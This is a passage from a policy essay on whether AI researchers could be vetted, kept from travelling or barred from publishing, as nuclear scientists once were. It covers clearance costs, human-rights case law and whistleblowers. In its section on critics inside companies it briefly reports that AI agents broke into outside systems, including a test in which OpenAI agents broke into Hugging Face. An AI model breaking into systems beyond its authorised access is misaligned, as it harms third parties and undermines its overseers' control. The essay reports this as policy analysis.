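European refugees and a British mission did some of the most important work at Los Alamos, but they did it in the United States under American rules. AI researchers, by contrast, work mainly in two rival countries, the United States and China. According to an analysis by *The Economist*, reported by City AM, half of the researchers presenting work in 2025 at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, had begun their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. The share who had begun in the United States fell from 20 to 12 per cent.

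American institutions still produce more research than those figures suggest. At another conference in 2026, the United States accounted for about 32 per cent of the papers, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), while mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half. Comparing two conferences is risky, but the gap between 12 and 32 per cent suggests that most researchers at American institutions started their careers abroad. Some have since become citizens, but a citizenship requirement for clearances could exclude many of the others.

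Such a rule would also miss most of the people building Chinese models. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of 271 DeepSeek authors and found that 145 had never worked outside China. Another 80 had worked or studied at an American institution, and most of them are now in China. The study looked only at people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so it does not show that most Chinese researchers leave the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed Chinese-born researchers who had presented at NeurIPS in 2019. It found that the United States was good at keeping those it already had, but was less sure that the country could still attract new ones.

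Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in the last year alone. Long clearance delays would probably discourage more of them. The United States could accept losing physicists this way, since few other countries had a nuclear programme for a rejected physicist to join.

The small number of leading employers makes control easier. Of 95 notable AI models released in 2025, companies produced 87 and universities only one, although universities publish most AI papers. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba together released 42. A government that vetted staff at a dozen or so companies would therefore reach many of the people who build leading models, much as the Department of Energy reaches weapons designers through its contractors. But the threat of losing a clearance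 would be weaker for AI researchers, who can join a start-up, a bank or a foreign company, whereas a nuclear warhead designer has hardly any other legal employer for that skill.

### What researchers have already published

American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940, little more than a year after its discovery, and kept important results from Germany. AI researchers published about 258,000 papers in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. A born-secret rule for AI would come years after most of the basic methods were published.

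Developers are more secretive about new work. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, and published that code freely for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size and training time of some of their largest models. So companies still have much to protect, including the practical judgement that papers leave out.

However, a rival that cannot see the newest American methods can still learn from Chinese ones. DeepSeek described its main models in papers that anyone can read. The median number of citations to its authors' work rose from 249 to 681 in a year. Some of that increase came from new authors and the passage of time, but the Hoover Institution attributes part of it to how quickly the field absorbed the company's 2025 research. Unless China adopted secrecy rules as well, American rules would keep only part of the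 field's knowledge unpublished.

### Chips and places of work

AI depends on rare equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips, and the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Governments could guard chip factories and data centres much as they guarded enrichment plants and reactors.

Workers at Hanford and Ozersk had to go where the plutonium was, but machine-learning researchers rarely have to visit the chips they use. Someone in London can start a training run in Texas, so a fence around the data centre would not enclose the researchers. Companies could require staff to work in guarded offices, and some already close off parts of their buildings, but the technology does not make this necessary.

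Smaller experiments are even harder to confine. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The draft treaty would leave a 16-chip cluster unmonitored. That is about a millionth of the world's capacity, but researchers can test many new methods on it. A few people with such a cluster would not need a closed city and might work in different countries.

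### What it would cost to vet them

The table below estimates the burden of investigating four of these groups for a top-secret clearance. DCSA charges most agencies $5,890 for such an investigation, plus $990 for international coverage, which AI researchers would often need because of their careers abroad (DCSA, 2025). The agency completed 142,800 of these investigations in the 2025 fiscal year.

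The last two columns use the National Research Council's example of polygraph screening, in which one person in 1,000 is a spy and the test flags 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of innocent people. Nobody has comparable error rates for background investigations.

| Group | Cost of investigations | Share of the agency's yearly output | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
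| 300 key people | $2.1 million | 0.2% | Probably none to catch | 48 |
| 5,000 company researchers | $34 million | 3.5% | 4 of 5 | 799 |
| 70,000 conference attendees | $482 million | 49% | 56 of 70 | 11,186 |
| 10 million people with basic skills | $69 billion | 70 years' worth | 8,000 of 10,000 | 1.6 million |

A government could afford to vet the first three groups. Continuous checks afterwards would add $83.40 a year for each person, or $5.8 million for all 70,000. These sums apply American prices to every country. American officials could not investigate researchers in China, so China would have to vet its own, and the United States would have to decide whether to believe the results.

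The capacity to process background checks is a greater difficulty, though not a prohibitive one. Overbaugh (2026) told Congress in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* that the backlog had fallen from a peak of 725,000 cases in 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026. According to the Performance Accountability Council, it had risen to 121,000 by the middle of the year, partly because continuous vetting had produced more alerts to follow up. Adding 70,000 AI researchers at once would return the backlog to roughly its level in mid-2025.

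The delay would probably cost AI companies more than the investigations. In early 2026, the fastest 90% of clearance cases for high-risk posts took an average of 148 days from start to finish. If 5,000 researchers had to stop sensitive work for that long, their employers would lose about 2,000 person-years of work. Letting them resume after a preliminary check, which takes about 24 days, would reduce the loss to about 330 person-years. The government could avoid most of the loss by letting existing staff keep working during their investigations, but that would include any spies among them.

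False positives are the most serious problem. As in the council's example, only about one flagged person in 200 would be a spy. At the leading companies, the test would flag nearly a sixth of the research staff. A stricter threshold would flag only 273 innocent people among the 70,000 but would catch just 14 of the 70 spies.

Foreign intelligence services have more reason to recruit at OpenAI than among conference attendees in general, so one spy in 1,000 may be too low an estimate for the leading companies. If one in 100 were a spy, the sensitive test would catch 40 of the 50 spies among the 5,000 researchers and flag 792 innocent people. About 95 per cent of those flagged would still be innocent. Companies would then have to choose between continuing to employ hundreds of people under suspicion and losing them, possibly to a competitor abroad.

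### Background checks by AI

If the AI tools for background checks that DiMolfetta described work well, the backlog will matter less, and governments could check more people more often. Software can compare a questionnaire with court records, travel histories and published papers much faster than an investigator can. For AI researchers, it could also look up their co-authors and past employers in several languages.

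Spies would still be rare if checks became cheaper. A government that used the savings to screen 500,000 people instead of 5,000 would flag a hundred times as many innocent people at the same error rates. A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If everyone flagged among the 70,000 went through a second check with the same accuracy, about 45 spies and 1,790 innocent people would still be flagged, so one flagged person in 41 would be a spy. But two programs that both treat relatives in China as a warning sign will tend to flag the same innocent people, so the second would add little.

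The Pentagon plans to use AI to check professors it funds for ties to China, after a watchdog criticised it for having too few staff. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports experts' warning that the software may misinterpret research partnerships and so hide real espionage, unless people make the final decision. This is a particular danger in AI research, where an ordinary researcher may have dozens of Chinese co-authors.

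AI lie detection looks even less promising. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) cites critics who argue that scanning speech, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing and would compound errors. AI is therefore more likely to speed up background checks than to make them much better at finding spies.

### Whether only a few hundred people matter

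The best argument that controls could work is that governments need to watch only the few hundred people who know how to build the most advanced models. Vetting 300 people would cost about $2 million and wrongly flag about 48, few enough for investigators to examine each case properly. Some evidence supports the idea of a small core. Only 31 people are named on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers, and that number did not change when the Hoover Institution added two papers to its original five. American weapons design also depended on a few dozen experienced people.

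But being in such a core does not show that nobody else could do the work. Ten of DeepSeek's 31 had never worked outside China, so they had reached the forefront of the field without training at an American company or university. If American officials had drawn up a list of important researchers in 2022, they would almost certainly have omitted these ten. Officials would have to keep identifying such people before they produced important work.

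A single listed person can also teach a new team which approaches failed and which are worth trying. Yang Zhilin took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese internet company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A travel ban could have prevented Yao's move, but Yang left as a new graduate, before most governments would have thought to list him.

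Chinese companies have also caught up quickly with American ones. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 points on Arena, a ranking of chatbots, while the best Chinese model scored below 1,000. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford HAI's findings, the lead has switched between American and Chinese models several times since early 2025, and by 2026 the gap between the best of each was about 2.7 per cent. The comparison covers only models available for testing, so it may understate the American lead. It also doesn't measure how much of the progress came from people changing jobs, since Chinese companies could also learn from published papers and from using American models.

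Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if only the United States stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If these estimates are right, companies well outside the leading group already have enough skilled people to continue development.

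Controls on a few hundred people could still slow progress. Followers have an easier task than leaders because they already know that a method works, so stopping the leaders would leave followers with less to copy. The delay would be longer if governments also limited computation, since a new team could then learn from only a few large experiments. On this evidence, restrictions on a small core might delay a rival by months or perhaps a few years. They would be a weak basis for a halt meant to last decades, because universities would train many replacements in that time.

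### When AI systems do the research

Controls on people will also achieve less as AI takes over more of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised Claude's work. In an October securities filing, reported by Infobae, Anthropic said Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

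Google DeepMind described a smaller effect. Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of the company's production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the same report. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The companies measured different things, so the figures do not show which had automated more. Both still relied heavily on people in autumn 2026.

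A simple calculation shows why the share matters for a research ban. Let *a* be the share of research that AI could continue without the banned researchers, and *h* the fraction of the remaining work that people would carry on illegally. The research that continues is then:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

If AI could continue none of the research by itself, a ban that cut human work to a tenth would leave 10 per cent of the research going. If AI could continue all of the 26 per cent that Claude led in August, 33 per cent would survive. That figure is too high for now, because the ban would also apply to the people who supervise Claude. But if *a*, the share that AI could continue by itself, reached 75 per cent, more than three-quarters of the research would survive the same ban.

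Automation might make surveillance easier, because investigators would have far fewer people to follow at a company that needed only 50 researchers. But each of those researchers could do more damage by copying the weights of a model that had learned to do research. A weapons designer who emigrated took away one person's judgement, which others could learn only slowly, whereas a company with hardly any experienced staff could use the copied model immediately.

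AI research done by machines leaves better evidence than human thought. Companies can record the instructions they give a model, the code it writes and the experiments it runs. Inspectors could search those records for banned work if the company had not altered them and the model ran on chips the inspectors knew about. A government trying to enforce a research ban at a highly automated company would probably learn more from the company's logs than from interviewing its staff.

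## Whether such controls on AI researchers could be justified

Checking a company's logs would be easier to justify than controlling its staff. Exit bans, compulsory interviews and limits on publishing interfere with freedoms that most governments have promised by treaty to respect. The treaties allow exceptions for national security, but a government must show that it needs each restriction.

### The right to leave a country

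Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own." A government may restrict this right only by law, and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992, but Americans cannot enforce it directly in US courts and rely instead on constitutional rulings such as *Kent v. Dulles*. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

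The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains when states may restrict freedom of movement. A restriction must achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The law must contain precise criteria, and officials must give reasons for their decisions. The committee said a restriction would fail, for example, if it stopped people from leaving a country "merely on the ground" that they hold state secrets. The committee's comments are not binding, but courts often follow them.

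The right covers holidays as well as emigration, and travellers do not have to justify their trips. The obstacles that worried the committee included demands for supporting statements from employers or relatives, which the Soviet Union made, and restrictions on families travelling together, which could result from China's reported approval rule for the families of some AI specialists. The committee accepted that a government may keep people out of military zones, but not that it may require a permit for ordinary travel inside the country. On that reading, a government could lawfully keep strangers out of a closed city, but it would be much harder to justify keeping residents in.

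A government that feared a catastrophe might also be able to invoke Article 4 of the treaty, which allows it to suspend some rights, including the right to leave, during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Even then, it may suspend them only as far as the situation strictly requires.

### Two Russians who knew secrets

Arkadiy Bartik worked for 19 years at a Russian state agency that designed rockets, and resigned in August 1996. A few months later his father fell ill in Germany. Officials refused Bartik a passport until 2001 because he had known state secrets.

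In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russia was trying to protect national security but could not see how the travel ban helped. Soviet officials had also read letters sent abroad and forbidden unsupervised contact with foreigners, so a travel ban had closed one of the few remaining ways to pass on a secret. By the 1990s, Bartik could have passed one on by meeting a foreigner in Russia. The Russian courts had checked whether his information was still secret, but had not considered whether a milder measure would protect it. The European Court ruled that Russia had violated his right to leave the country and awarded him €3,000 for distress.

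Sergey Soltysyak, an officer at the Baikonur space launch site, had a weaker case than Bartik in one respect, because in 1999 he had signed a contract accepting possible limits on his travel in return for a 20 per cent pay rise. When he retired in 2004, officials refused him a passport, so he could not visit his aunt and uncle in Latvia. The government argued that his consent distinguished his case from Bartik's. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because his consent did not make a travel ban necessary if the ban did not protect secrets. The court also dismissed as conjecture the government's claim that spies or terrorists might abduct him abroad. By then Russia was the only member of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, that still restricted private trips abroad to protect secrets.

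These rulings are less helpful to someone whose value lies in tacit knowledge. Bartik could have put a test result in a letter, but a company that wants a researcher's judgement usually has to hire the researcher. The cases also concerned private trips. The judges noted, without criticism, that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine restricted permanent emigration by people who had known secrets. Even if a government may not stop a leading AI researcher from taking a holiday, it could therefore argue that it may stop the researcher from moving to a rival company.

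A travel ban would not stop AI researchers from advising a foreign team by video call or running its experiments from home. To prevent this, a government would also have to monitor their communications, and the combined controls would be much like the Soviet system.

### Research, publishing and teaching

Article 19 of the same treaty protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information, again with an exception for national security. A second UN treaty, on economic, social and cultural rights, requires governments to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research". Of the two, the United States has ratified only the first and China only the second.

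The First Amendment would be the main obstacle to a research ban in the United States. A limit on large training runs would regulate conduct, much like the ban on running a reactor without a licence, and would probably survive a challenge. The draft treaty on superintelligence would also forbid people to publish or teach banned research. That would restrict speech because of its content, which American courts rarely allow. The Supreme Court also called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment" in 1967.

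The government's best precedent for a ban on teaching may be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let it forbid Americans to train foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the UN. Americans could still teach those skills to everyone else, whereas the draft treaty would forbid teaching banned research to anyone. It is unclear whether the treaty would still let a lecturer explain methods already in textbooks.

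Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting publication and funding. Funding restrictions would be easy to defend because they don't forbid anyone to do the research, but they would have little effect on companies that pay for their own work. Restricting publication would have more effect but would be much harder to defend legally.

### What researchers have agreed to

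Most American weapons scientists accepted restrictions when they took a secret job, and those who objected could do other kinds of physics. American courts give such agreements more weight than the judges gave Soltysyak's. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. He had to give up the profits.

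Most AI researchers have not agreed to such controls. They have signed confidentiality agreements with their employers, but these do not let a government monitor them after they change jobs or decide whether they may go abroad. A government could make restrictions a condition of future work. That would be fair to a student choosing a career, but much less fair to someone with ten years in the field, who would have to accept the new terms or find another profession.

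A control that comes with a particular job is easier to justify, because people can refuse the job and the control can end soon after they leave it. The born-secret rule applies to knowledge, so people who never took a secret job can break it, but it does not limit where they live or travel.

Controls that attach to a person, such as exit permission or the draft treaty's plan to monitor the employment of former researchers, are the hardest to defend. They continue after the person resigns, and they depend on a guess about what that person might do. Soviet officials were still citing Sakharov's secrets nearly eighteen years after they had taken him off weapons work.

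### The argument from catastrophe

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They point out that governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

A simple calculation shows the force of this argument. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without a control, *r* the share of that risk that the control removes, and *N* the number of people alive. The expected number of lives saved is:

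*p* × *r* × *N*

If *p* is 10 per cent and *N* is 8 billion, a control that removed only a thousandth of the risk would save 800,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. That is more than ten times the number of people who attend the top AI conferences, so restricting all of those people's careers would seem a small harm by comparison.

But *r* is almost entirely guesswork, and it could be negative. If monitoring deterred the one employee who would have exposed a dangerous project from speaking out, it could increase the risk by a thousandth, and the same calculation would give 800,000 lives lost. Large stakes make it more important to choose the right control but don't help identify it. The calculation must also count only what a control adds to milder ones. If limits on chips would prevent most of the danger, exit bans must be judged by how much they reduce the rest.

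The comparison with nuclear power has a similar weakness, because nuclear safety rules apply mostly to plants, their owners and staff who chose to work there. They are a better precedent for regulating AI companies than for tracking everyone with the relevant skills.

Researchers also disagree about *p*. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most put the chance lower. The public seems to favour caution. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever.

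Neither survey shows that people would accept controls on individual researchers, and neither does *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees had signed by October 2026. The closest evidence is from Ball and Gerber's survey, in which most of the Russian scientists approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

### Mistakes, misuse and bans that never end

Supporters of a halt can answer doubts about *p* by saying that governments could lift a mistaken ban, whereas nobody could undo extinction. This is a good answer if governments do lift such bans, but Russia's record on travel is discouraging. In 1996, when applying to join the Council of Europe, Russia undertook to stop restricting foreign travel by people who knew state secrets "with immediate effect". In 2018, the European Court of Human Rights upheld complaints in ten more cases in *Berkovich and Others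 v. Russia* and asked the Council of Europe's governments to work out what Russia had to change. The next year, a Russian commission confirmed a travel ban on another applicant until July 2023, according to court papers on Lexploria, a legal database. Russia left the court's jurisdiction in 2022 with the restriction still in its law.

The draft treaty's restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment (the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods work. They add that world leaders might also want to solve unemployment, geopolitical instability and the concentration of power first. Each extra condition would give a government that had grown used to its new powers another reason to keep them. A fixed end date for the restrictions would help, because officials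 would have to justify renewing them.

Officials could also apply the controls to the wrong people. The Human Rights Committee calls it a clear violation to restrict travel on the basis of national origin, birth or political opinion. A rule that doesn't mention nationality can still discriminate by national origin if investigators treat relatives in China as a warning sign. The China Initiative was officially about theft and espionage, but it left many scientists of Chinese descent feeling unsafe in the United States. The draft treaty would be fairer in this respect, since it would apply to everyone who had done the relevant research.

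Political misuse is harder to prevent because it often looks like ordinary security work. Oppenheimer had lied to security officers and Sakharov knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, so in both cases officials had a plausible security reason to act against someone whose advice or opinions they disliked. Review by an independent judge who could see the secret evidence would provide some protection. But American courts generally refuse to review the merits of a clearance decision, so clearances for AI researchers would need a stronger right of appeal than the current system offers.

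### Critics inside the companies

Much of what the public knows about dangerous AI comes from the people these controls would cover. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report crimes, and the dangers the employees feared were not yet illegal.

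A warning in September 2026 reached a much larger audience, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and company leaders signed a safety accord with President Trump. Companies were also disclosing that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, so Coxon's resignation was probably only one cause of these responses. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

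On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate. He said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email.

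OpenAI, however, said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the company had been making up its policies for the investigation as it went along. They said Wang had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, had asked for her access to end, and had reported it when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. They also said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

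Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Companies need rules on confidential information, and someone who wants to warn the public can still break them carelessly. But a clearance system could make speaking out riskier. The three published their side a week after the news broke, and the worst OpenAI could do as an employer was to dismiss them. If their work had been secret, they might have risked prosecution for describing it, and losing a clearance could have kept them out of similar jobs at every other company. A person can warn that AI might cause extinction without revealing a secret, but specific evidence of a danger is often confidential.

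Whistleblower laws could reduce this problem, though the existing ones are weak. California passed a law in 2025 to protect AI staff who report serious dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The draft treaty's protections for informants would go further, but they mainly cover people who report breaches of the treaty or activities that could cause extinction. A researcher who revealed that officials were misusing their powers to monitor scientists might not qualify.

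### Which measures the arguments allow

The table ranks the main measures from least to most intrusive, judged by how much each affects a person's life outside work. The third column assumes the risk of catastrophe is as large as Scher and colleagues believe.

| Measure | What it attaches to | Support from the risk of catastrophe | Could it meet the objections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and checks of company records | Equipment and companies | Strong | Yes |
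| Vetting for a few sensitive posts | A job | Moderate, since it may prevent theft but does not stop research | Yes, with individual evidence and an independent appeal |
| Reporting private trips abroad | A job | Weak | Yes, while the person holds the job |
| A ban on specified experiments | An activity | Strong if limits on chips are not enough | Perhaps, with a narrow definition and an end date |
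| A ban on publishing or teaching the results | Knowledge | Strong on the same condition | Rarely, and only for specific dangerous details |
| Interviews and employment checks for former researchers | A person | Moderate | Only if people can refuse |
| Exit permission and exit bans | A person | Weak | Only for an individual, with evidence and a court's approval |
| Closed towns and limits on relatives | A person and their family | Very weak | No |

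The two sides could agree more about exit bans than their general arguments suggest. Someone who wants a worldwide halt because they expect a catastrophe has little reason to want exit bans, since an emigrating researcher would find the same work banned abroad unless the new country had not joined the halt. Exit bans are more useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but that is a much weaker reason to override the right to leave than preventing extinction.

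The main disagreement is over banning experiments and publications, and it depends on how long limits on chips would work on their own. A narrow research ban might be the least intrusive measure that worked if those limits would soon fail, but governments would have no good reason to restrict what researchers study or teach if the limits would last. The evidence so far does not settle this, so the most defensible course is to start with rules on chips and company records. A new method that made dangerous AI cheap to train would be a reason to go further.
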